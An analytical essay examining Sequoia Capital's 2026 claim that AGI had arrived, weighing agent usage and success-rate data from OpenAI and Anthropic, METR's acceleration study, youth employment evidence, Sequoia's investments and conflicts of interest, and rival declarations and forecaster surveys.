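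Running time is a more direct check on Sequoia's prediction. Until June, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours, so some agents must have been running at the same time. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. OpenAI's September figures include subagents, which an agent starts by itself, so someone who starts one agent that starts three more may count as running four. Even so, Sequoia's prediction that people would have several agents running all day had come true in at least one company by autumn.

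The habit also spread beyond researchers. In a separate report on its own departments, OpenAI said that legal, finance and recruiting staff switched mostly to Codex, its coding agent, around April 2026. The average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85% of their output tokens with it. That percentage exaggerates the change, because an agent produces a lot of text as it works, while a chatbot produces only its answer. But lawyers and recruiters are two of the professions on Sequoia's list, and few of them would have used a tool built for programmers if it only wrote code.

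Most of the agents' work is still fairly junior. OpenAI sorted their output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January the agents mainly wrote code. By August they also did a lot of technical troubleshooting and monitored training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during the year, and one dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

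Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% by August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is close to what Sequoia meant by managing agents. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in these estimates, so the 26% figure may be off by a good deal. But the February figure would have to be off by far more to support the claim that Claude was working as an AI researcher in January.

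OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. By an intern it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sequoia, however, had said eight months before the announcement that an earlier OpenAI system could already do a researcher's job.

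Its researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. But the choice was hypothetical, and people are bad at judging how much such tools help them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers thought AI tools were speeding them up, but their tasks took 19% longer with the tools than without. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people's ability to judge their own speed probably hasn't. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in its May review of an Anthropic risk report.

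The interviews behind OpenAI's November report are more mixed. Researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

### How often the agents succeed

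OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them, since heavy use doesn't show that the work is good. For its September report, it used an AI agent as a classifier to review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the task succeeded. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. For November, it updated the method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

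The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's November figures, as EconoTimes reports them. The last two rows are rough calculations from those figures, using the same logistic curve that METR fits to its tests and placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
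| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the implied horizon doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months Sequoia assumed, but at 80% it hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because each curve is based on only two points and 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either group. Still, they show how agents could improve quickly at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

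OpenAI cautions that better models may not explain all of the improvement, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers learned which tasks agents can handle and stopped assigning the rest, success would rise even if the models hadn't improved. But the figures would understate the models' progress if researchers grew more ambitious and assigned vaguer work.

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. Both are technical jobs in the same company and close to what language models do best, but an average success rate would be badly misleading for at least one of them.

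Unaided success is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who intervenes once in a task that would have taken all day still saves most of the day. Needing help matters more for Sequoia's claim than for the researcher's productivity, because Grady and Huang define AGI as the ability to figure things out and describe agents that notice their own mistakes.

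### Ramez Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks figures like these discredit the popular charts of AI progress. He compared them with estimates that forecasters make by converting a model's score on a general capability index into a METR-style time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He took Google's figure from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes how the model performs.

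Naam's other ratios allow a rough estimate of the internal horizons. Dividing the 26.7-hour extrapolation he disputes by his ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure roughly matches the 16 minutes that the rough curve above gave from the company's published success rates. If his ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the benchmark-based estimate for the companies' own models is a little over six hours.

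Simple measurement error can't explain a gap this large. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for errors in METR's human times, which would still leave a factor of 14. A better explanation is that the two sides measure different things, in at least four ways.

One difference is what counts as success. METR gives an agent clear instructions and scores the result with a program. At OpenAI, a task fails the unaided standard if a person intervenes, and people intervene for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability, such as a badly worded request or a change of mind. This matters especially at an 80% success rate. If no agent could complete 15% of the tasks researchers delegate unaided, because the request is wrong or the experiment cannot work, allowing for those tasks would roughly double OpenAI's implied 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to about 33. If the share were above 20%,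 even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Critics put a version of this objection to Naam.

METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times professionals who are new to the problem, whereas OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would need. A researcher who wrote the surrounding code might fix a fault in 15 minutes that would take a capable newcomer two hours. If the classifier's estimate assumes someone like the researcher, the same task would be eight times as long on METR's scale.

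Nobody measured the longer of the two horizons, either. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so forecasters extrapolate from other benchmarks for the newest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, for example, starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, converts the next model's gain on the index into 2.86 doublings, and arrives at 87 hours. Over several doublings, a small error in the conversion grows into a large error in the estimate.

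Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look wider. In METR's tests, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. On OpenAI's real tasks, the ratio implied above is about eight, because success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Comparing the tests with the real tasks at 50% would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to roughly 16.

A factor of 16 is still very large, and Naam is right about what it means in practice. Anyone who relies on a benchmark to tell a company that an agent will do a day's work unaided is likely to be wrong most of the time. Benchmarks are a better guide to what a model can do on a well-defined problem, while usage data are a better guide to what it gets done in a normal office. If Sequoia's 30 minutes of reliable work meant tasks that would take a person 30 minutes, completed 80% of the time, that was more than OpenAI's own researchers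 got from much better agents in October.

The usage data are also limited because they all come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's staff have unlimited access to the newest models and know their weaknesses, which should raise the success rate, but they also work on some of the hardest problems in software, which should lower it. A firm that processes insurance claims could have a much higher or lower success rate.

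### METR's study of Anthropic

Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, but Anthropic did let outsiders examine internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computation for the analysis.

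METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, published by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

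When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The timing of the acceleration is also debatable. The blogger dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a jump with no change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

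METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80% is too high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula in which

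progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If both doubled, progress would double. If only labour doubled, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times as fast, so the labour would account for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, though, and an incentive is not a purchase record. One could also credit AI with part of the computing power's contribution, since the company would have had less use for the extra machines without it.

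A more direct measure is how much code people finish. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because agents don't cut unneeded code. Epoch AI tried to account for such differences in code quality and length by having three AI models estimate how long an unaided engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex program. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

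METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note explaining that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it lists what it had to leave out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question of how much AI contributed.

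The redactions matter partly because Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, also believed that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic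 acceleration" threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

If METR is right, agents were doing enough useful research by autumn 2026 to speed up one of the world's most technically demanding companies. But METR measured the speed-up with benchmarks, which consist of well-specified tasks, and the work that produced it was largely programming. The finding is strong evidence that agents had become valuable to AI researchers, but it does little to show that they could do most other jobs.

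### Young workers

If companies could use agents in place of people, they might hire fewer people. Hiring of beginners should fall first, because beginners get the well-defined tasks that agents handle best.

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can open because one group loses jobs or because the other gains them, so the figure doesn't mean that AI took the jobs of 19% of the exposed group. The title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October France's central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

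The French figures offer little support for Sequoia's claim because of their timing. The decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, three years before the agents that Grady and Huang call AGI, so long-horizon agents didn't start it. Chatbots may have contributed. The rise in interest rates that year may have too, since it hit technology companies particularly hard and many exposed jobs are in technology.

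Even a fall in employment that AI clearly caused would not show that the AI was general. Word processors greatly reduced the need for typists but could not do anything else a typist could. Employers can also cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, and some will be mistaken.

The lack of a large effect on total employment proves just as little. If an agent could do everything a junior bookkeeper does, and 5% of employers adopted it in its first year and halved their junior hiring, total hiring of junior bookkeepers would fall by 2.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary dip in the economy. Adoption takes time because companies have to connect an agent to their records, satisfy their lawyers and find out by trial what it gets wrong. Even OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, who worked at the same company as the agent's makers, took until about April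 to use it for most of their AI work. OpenAI also kept hiring people. EconoTimes reports that new recruits were one reason its safety research grew between January and September, the same months in which agents began to work more hours than its staff.

A steady headcount with fewer beginners hired is roughly what one would expect if experienced workers were handing small tasks to agents and checking the results. Firms worried about the economy would produce much the same pattern, because a hiring freeze without layoffs also affects young workers first. Economists could separate the two explanations by comparing whom similar firms in the same industry hired before and after some of them gave agents real work.

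## What interested parties and surveys say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on agents that they sell. Sequoia Capital has a similar but less direct interest, because it owns shares in both companies and in many start-ups that build on their models. Grady and Huang cite no test for their claim that coding agents had just crossed a threshold, so readers have only their judgment on that point. How far to trust that judgment depends partly on Sequoia's financial interest and partly on whether people with less to gain agreed.

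### Sequoia's holdings

Sequoia has invested in all eight start-ups whose products Grady and Huang compare to professionals. Grady works with three of them, Harvey, Day AI and OpenEvidence, according to his Sequoia staff profile, *Pat Grady*. Sequoia's website has pages for several of the others. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026) describes Ricursive as Sequoia-backed, and VCBacked's *Sequoia Capital Portfolio Companies* lists Ricursive's $300 million funding round among the firm's 2026 investments. Sequoia led XBOW's $20 million seed round, according to de Moor's *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW* (2023). Traversal raised its first $48 million in two rounds led by Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, according to Traversal's *Announcing our Seed and Series A from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins*.

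Sequoia has also backed the companies behind the four general models that readers can supposedly "hire" today. Sequoia's *Our Companies* dates the firm's partnership with Anthropic to 2026.

| Company | Product in the essay | Sequoia's link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Investor since 2021 (Sequoia) |
| Anthropic | Claude, Claude Code | Investor since 2026 (Sequoia) |
| xAI | Grok | On its company list (Sequoia) |
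| Google | Gemini | On its company list, as an early investment (Sequoia) |
| Harvey | Law associate | Investor since 2023 (Sequoia) |
| Day AI | Sales staff | Investor since 2023 (Sequoia) |
| OpenEvidence | Specialist doctor | Investor since 2024 (Sequoia) |
| Traversal | Site reliability engineer | Investor since 2024 (Sequoia) |
| XBOW | Penetration tester | Led the seed round (de Moor) |
| Juicebox | Recruiter | On its company list (Sequoia) |
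| Harmonic | Mathematician | On its company list (Sequoia) |
| Ricursive | Chip designers | Investor by January 2026 (TBPN Digest) |

Grady and Huang write "We are investors", but they never mention that Sequoia had invested in the companies they list. Founders in San Francisco would have known about most of these investments, but a hospital manager reading that OpenEvidence "functions as a specialist" might not have.

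Anthropic is the most delicate case, because its Claude Code is the essay's first example of AGI. The essay came out two weeks into 2026, so Sequoia probably completed its first investment in Anthropic afterwards. But large funding rounds take weeks to arrange, so the firm may well have been considering the investment when two of its partners praised the product.

In the essay's invented search for a recruit, the agent begins with people at Datadog, Temporal and LangChain, and Sequoia has invested in the last two. Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, is one of the ten people whom Grady and Huang thank for reviewing drafts. At least six of the other nine worked at OpenAI (Noam Brown, Isa Fulford, Nick Turley and Dan Roberts) or Anthropic (Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann), the two laboratories whose products the essay features most. Roberts had earlier been an AI fellow at Sequoia.

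These reviewers knew the systems better than almost anyone, so they could have caught technical mistakes. But they were a poor check on the claim that AGI is here, because nearly all of them had careers or shares that depended on the same technology. Reviewing a draft also doesn't mean endorsing it, and some may have told Grady and Huang that they disagreed.

### How a stake affects testimony

Sequoia could gain from the announcement because the value of a private company's shares depends on what the next investor will pay, and investors pay more if they believe the company's technology is a turning point. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, describes this effect openly in *Narrative power in the AI era*, which says "Bigger stories unlock bigger checks" and traces how OpenAI moved from promising a useful assistant to promising AGI and then superintelligence.

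The claim may impress customers too. Traversal lists *2026: This is AGI* under "Awards & Recognition" on its website, next to two prizes from the magazine Fast Company. A visitor who doesn't know that Sequoia is one of Traversal's main investors would take the mention for an outside opinion.

The essay may also have helped Sequoia compete for deals. Good founders can choose their investors, and they tend to prefer ones who share their ambitions. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes how hard the firm pursued Etched, an AI chip maker it had turned down in 2023, when the founders were still students. When Etched later raised more money, Grady, Huang and a former leader of the firm joined one of the founders on a plane, another partner hosted him at his home in Los Angeles, and a delegation went to look at the chip designs. Huang's profile now lists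 Etched as a 2026 investment. A long-horizon agent uses far more computation than a chatbot, so a boom in agents would be very good for Etched.

None of this makes the claim false. It changes how much a reader should learn from hearing it. In terms of probability,

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | AGI is here) / P(statement | AGI is not here)

Suppose a neutral expert would announce AGI 80% of the time if it had arrived and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The announcement multiplies the odds by 8, so a reader who began at 50% should move to about 89%. Suppose an investor with a large AI portfolio would announce it 90% of the time if it had arrived and 60% of the time if it hadn't. That announcement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the same reader should move to 60%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a statement from an interested party still counts slightly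 in favour of a claim. It would count against the claim only if investors were more likely to announce AGI when it hadn't arrived than when it had.

Sequoia's financial interest is a reason to doubt only the claims that readers have to take on trust. XBOW's first place in HackerOne's ranking is equally good evidence no matter who funded XBOW. But Grady and Huang give no way to check their statement that agents crossed a threshold "in the last few weeks."

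They have some independent support on that point. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Because he was publicly contradicting himself, this is better evidence of a sudden improvement than an investor's word. However, it is evidence of how useful coding agents had become, not of whether they were AGI.

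### Disagreement within Sequoia

Within about six weeks, Sequoia published two dates for AGI that are at least four years apart, which suggests that its holdings don't dictate what its partners write. In December 2025, before Grady and Huang's essay, another partner published Sequoia's *AI in 2026* (2025), which predicts that 2026 will be the "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI. It reports a new consensus that AGI would come "in the 2030s, at earliest", and predicts that people outside Silicon Valley will come to share this view during the year.

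The December essay attributes the consensus partly to an interview with Karpathy, who was among those changing their minds about agents around then. But its writer may have agreed with Grady and Huang about what agents could do. Neither essay gives a threshold for AGI, and someone who uses the term to mean a system that transforms the whole economy can accept every example in the January essay and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

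The two essays give founders nearly the same advice. The December one predicts that start-ups will reach $1 billion in revenue faster than ever, points out that founders already use agents for legal work, recruiting and sales, and warns against waiting for a sudden breakthrough to "carry us straight to the finish line". Grady and Huang also urged founders not to wait. Sequoia evidently wanted people to start companies whether or not AGI had arrived, so its commercial interest explains the advice better than the headline.

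One of Huang's predictions on TBPN shows how little the advice depends on the label "AGI". She expected "agent-led growth", in which agents rather than people choose what software a company buys. According to TBPN Digest, Claude Code was already recommending one company's databases and another's web hosting to its users. A founder who believes this should make products that agents can use easily, whether or not Claude Code is AGI.

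Grady and Huang's own record also counts against bias as the only explanation for their claim. They already worked with OpenAI in July 2024, when they wrote in *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, published by Sequoia Capital, that the great progress of language models "may turn out to be necessary but not sufficient for AGI". They wanted a system that could learn new skills and still be dependable in the ones it had. A stake they held throughout can't by itself explain why they changed their minds. But they acknowledged that the agents of January 2026 sometimes went confidently down the wrong path, so those agents didn't meet the standard of reliability Grady and Huang had set in 2024. They lowered their standard as the technology improved, and their 2026 essay doesn't mention the earlier one.

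### Where Sequoia put its money

An investor's bets are usually better evidence of its beliefs than its essays, because a wrong bet loses money. In August 2026 Sequoia committed $10 billion to AI and "reindustrialization", meaning manufacturing, defence, robotics, energy and supply chains. The Next Web's *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* calls this the biggest commitment in the firm's 54 years. The commitment followed a $7 billion fund earlier in the year and a larger stake in Anthropic.

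The sum is good evidence that Sequoia's leaders, including Grady, expected AI to be enormously valuable, but it isn't much evidence that AGI existed in January. A firm could make the same bet because it expected AGI in 2030, or because it thought ordinary AI would be profitable. The Next Web also interprets the plan as a hedge, because factories and power plants would keep some of their value if AI software turned out to be overpriced, and because owning more of Anthropic protects a firm that had leaned towards OpenAI and xAI.

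Huang's newer investments are harder to reconcile with the January essay. Her profile at Sequoia Capital describes her as "very AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming or here. Yet it says that Standard Intelligence, which she first backed in 2026, is "building aligned AGI" by training on video of computer screens. Another of her investments, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner" that learns from experience without any language model.

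Sequoia can consistently fund a second route to something that already exists if that route might be cheaper or better. But a company that is still building AGI must define it in a way that Claude Code doesn't satisfy. Sequoia seems to use "AGI" loosely for what agents can do now and more strictly for what some of its companies are trying to make.

### How widely people discussed the essay

Liu, who replied to Sequoia in City AM, wrote that the essay had dominated conversation among people building AI. He runs an AI company and was describing his own circle, so his claim needs some support from other sources.

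The essay got well beyond Sequoia's own readers. TBPN had the authors on its show within two days, an investment blog reprinted the opening that month, and City AM ran a column on it in London. In February, the newsletter writer Tree of Woe called it a "white paper" in *Well, That Happened Fast* and treated it as an early sign that opinion was converging. But one would expect a handful of mentions for almost any bold statement from a famous investor, and none of these includes a count of readers.

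The only numbers are YouTube view counts for the follow-up, the April keynote by Sequoia's partners, which the firm posted as "This is AGI". In a list of videos that traeai captured, the keynote had 4,500 views after seven hours, while an interview from the same event, titled "Demis Hassabis: We're Three Quarters of the Way to AGI", had 77,000 after a day. The interview was gaining views between two and a half and five times as fast, depending on how YouTube rounded "1 day". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is far better known than either Grady or Huang, so the gap is weak evidence of which opinion people preferred. It does suggest that, by April, Sequoia's announcement was not drawing a large audience on its own.

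Tree of Woe treats whether opinions are converging and whether they are correct as separate questions. This is sensible because ten people who announce AGI after reading each other provide little more evidence than one. Sloan's declaration, which Willison quoted on 7 January, came a week before Sequoia's, so at least Sloan's didn't depend on Sequoia's.

### Sequoia's later statements

Sequoia repeated the claim in April at AI Ascent, its annual conference in San Francisco, before more than 150 founders and researchers. Grady compared AI to the car rather than a faster horse, and said that "the cars have arrived". Huang declared 2026 the year of agents. A third partner, Konstantine Buhler, argued that AI was "about to" change cognitive work as much as the Industrial Revolution had changed manual labour.

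The keynote's title was as bold as the essay's, but its wording was sometimes more careful. Buhler described the transformation as "about to" happen. Sequoia Capital's summary of the talks doesn't mention AGI.

SuanNi's *Sequoia Says AGI Is Here* reports that the partners also argued that agents compress a hundred-year ambition into a hundred days. In January, Grady and Huang had expected agents to manage a century of expert work by 2037. The new claim is about speed, and it may require much less progress than it seems to. A century of working hours is about 200,000, and a hundred days contain 2,400 hours. If the work could be divided perfectly, 84 agents running day and night at a human pace would finish it in time. Companies already run more than that. The hard part is whether a hundred-year ambition can be divided into 84 parallel jobs, and running more agents doesn't solve that.

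Linas Beliūnas reported on 2 October, in "Sequoia's Private AI Briefing", that Grady had used a September briefing to date AGI to November 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, the model Grady had named on TBPN, that November. November 2025 is also the early end of the longer period he had given in January.

Grady dates AGI's arrival to November 2025, and naming a month makes his claim easier to test. It commits him to the view that an agent with a 50% time horizon of about five hours on software tasks was already AGI. Much stronger models were available by the following September, and he could have moved the date to that summer without many people objecting. Because he chose November, later successes such as the unit distance problem and Fable 5.2's 41% on the Remote Labor Index can't show that AGI had already arrived.

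### Other declarations and denials

*AGI is here*, a late February post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, made the same claim using an unusual standard. Its writer tried to recall what they would have expected of AGI back in 2018, before the release of GPT-2, and listed abilities such as novel reasoning, planning actions nobody had envisioned, and achieving goals, including ones the system sets for itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February, seemed to the writer to have these abilities.

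Using an old standard is a good defence against the AI effect that Grady worried about, but it relies on memory. Someone impressed by a new model may misremember the standard as roughly what the model can do. The post also implies a later date than Grady's. Its writer had used the two new models for a little over two weeks and had begun to draw the conclusion only "in the past day or so".

Hassabis disagreed with all of them. In July 2026 he still thought AGI was a few years away, which fits the "three quarters" of his April interview. He has long defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and an AI that can't learn from experience as people do falls short of that standard. He runs one of the laboratories, and although he isn't boasting that AGI has arrived, "a few years away" also suits a laboratory, because it gives investors reason to think that the prize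 is near and that the research still needs funding.

Another venture capitalist, Marc Andreessen, made his own declaration in May. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also invests heavily in AI, so his statement deserves about as much skepticism as Sequoia's.

| Date | Who | Verdict on AGI | Standard | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A partner at Sequoia | 2030s at the earliest | None given | Invests in AI |
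| 7 January 2026 | Sloan, as quoted by Willison | Here | Language models aren't limited to one purpose | Novelist, no evident stake |
| 14 January 2026 | Grady and Huang of Sequoia Capital | Here | The ability to figure things out | Invest in AI |
| February 2026 | Chen and colleagues, in *Nature* | Here | Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Academics |
| February 2026 | *AGI is here* | Here | What the writer would have expected in 2018 | None evident |
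| July 2026 | Hassabis | A few years away | All the abilities of the human mind | Runs Google DeepMind |
| November 2026 | Mollick | "Almost" | Matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Teaches and writes about AI |

People's verdicts on Sequoia's claim corresponded more closely to their standards for AGI than to their interests. A novelist and four academics with little to gain agreed with Sequoia, while the head of a laboratory and one of Sequoia's partners did not. Everyone who thought AGI had arrived by February used a standard that contained no number.

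Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would once have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. That gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to deny it. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They have since removed AGI as a trigger altogether, so what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 could not affect Microsoft's rights.

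The change makes statements by OpenAI's leaders somewhat easier to interpret by removing one large motive. It also ended the best chance of something like an official ruling. A panel deciding whether Microsoft kept its rights would have needed an exact definition, evidence from both sides and reasons for its decision, none of which an essay or a launch event requires. Dropping the trigger suggests that neither company wanted so much money to depend on a term that nobody could define, even after they had considered using $100 billion in profit as the test.

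### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's interest, but they make the wording of the question more important. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published that June, gives median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

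These dates don't necessarily contradict Sequoia's claim, because the milestone is far stricter. The word "every" means that the date depends on the last occupation in which AI overtakes people. If AI overtook the best accountants, translators and programmers in 2030 but didn't overtake the best diplomats until 2050, the right answer would be 2050. The 90th percentile makes the milestone stricter still, because an AI as good as the typical lawyer would be worse than half of all lawyers. A forecaster could agree that the agents of January 2026 were able to figure things out and still answer 2050.

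The assumption that the milestone arrives this century matters as well. For a forecaster who thinks it will do so with probability q, and whose median on that assumption is 2050,

P(milestone by 2050) = 0.5 × q

Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century and, assuming it is reached by then, gives a median date of 2050. That forecaster sees only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050. Without the assumption, the median would be later, at the date that has a 62.5% chance of being soon enough if the milestone is reached this century. A headline that says "experts expect AGI in 2050" makes such forecasters sound more pessimistic about AGI in Sequoia's sense, and more confident about the date, than they are.

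The survey does conflict with another part of Sequoia's essay. If agents could complete a century of expert work of any kind by 2037, as Grady and Huang projected, it would be strange if AI still trailed the best professionals in some desk job for another decade or more. The median respondents evidently didn't expect progress in software to carry over so quickly to everything else.

Wording alone can greatly change the dates that surveys produce. In the older survey of AI researchers that the RAND report discusses, two questions that many readers would take to be the same gave median dates 69 years apart.

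Opinions also changed faster than surveys could measure. According to 80,000 Hours, its host Rob Wiblin recorded a video explaining why experts' timelines to AGI had lengthened over the previous year, but by the time he published it, they were shortening again. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel after timelines had begun to shorten, but before the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September.

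Anthropic polled its staff and American adults on a narrower question in August 2026. "The AI expectations gap", published on 16 October, reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

Anthropic's staff have an obvious interest because many of them own shares in the company, and those who answered may be more enthusiastic than those who didn't. These biases probably don't account for the whole gap. If only half the staff had replied and the rest were evenly divided, the overall figure would still be about 70%. Staff also see models before the public does, so some of the difference may reflect better information. A survey can't easily separate the effect of that information from loyalty or wishful thinking, because the same people have both the information and the shares.

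A Nobel-level discovery is also a poor proxy for AGI. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a system that does only one task. A respondent could expect many more such discoveries by 2030 from similarly narrow systems. It would also be consistent to believe that AGI is already here but can't make a Nobel-level discovery, since almost no people can.

Anthropic also found that its staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do. This finding is more relevant to Sequoia's claim, which is about the present. If the staff had only been promoting their product, they would probably have exaggerated its current abilities as well as its future ones. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.
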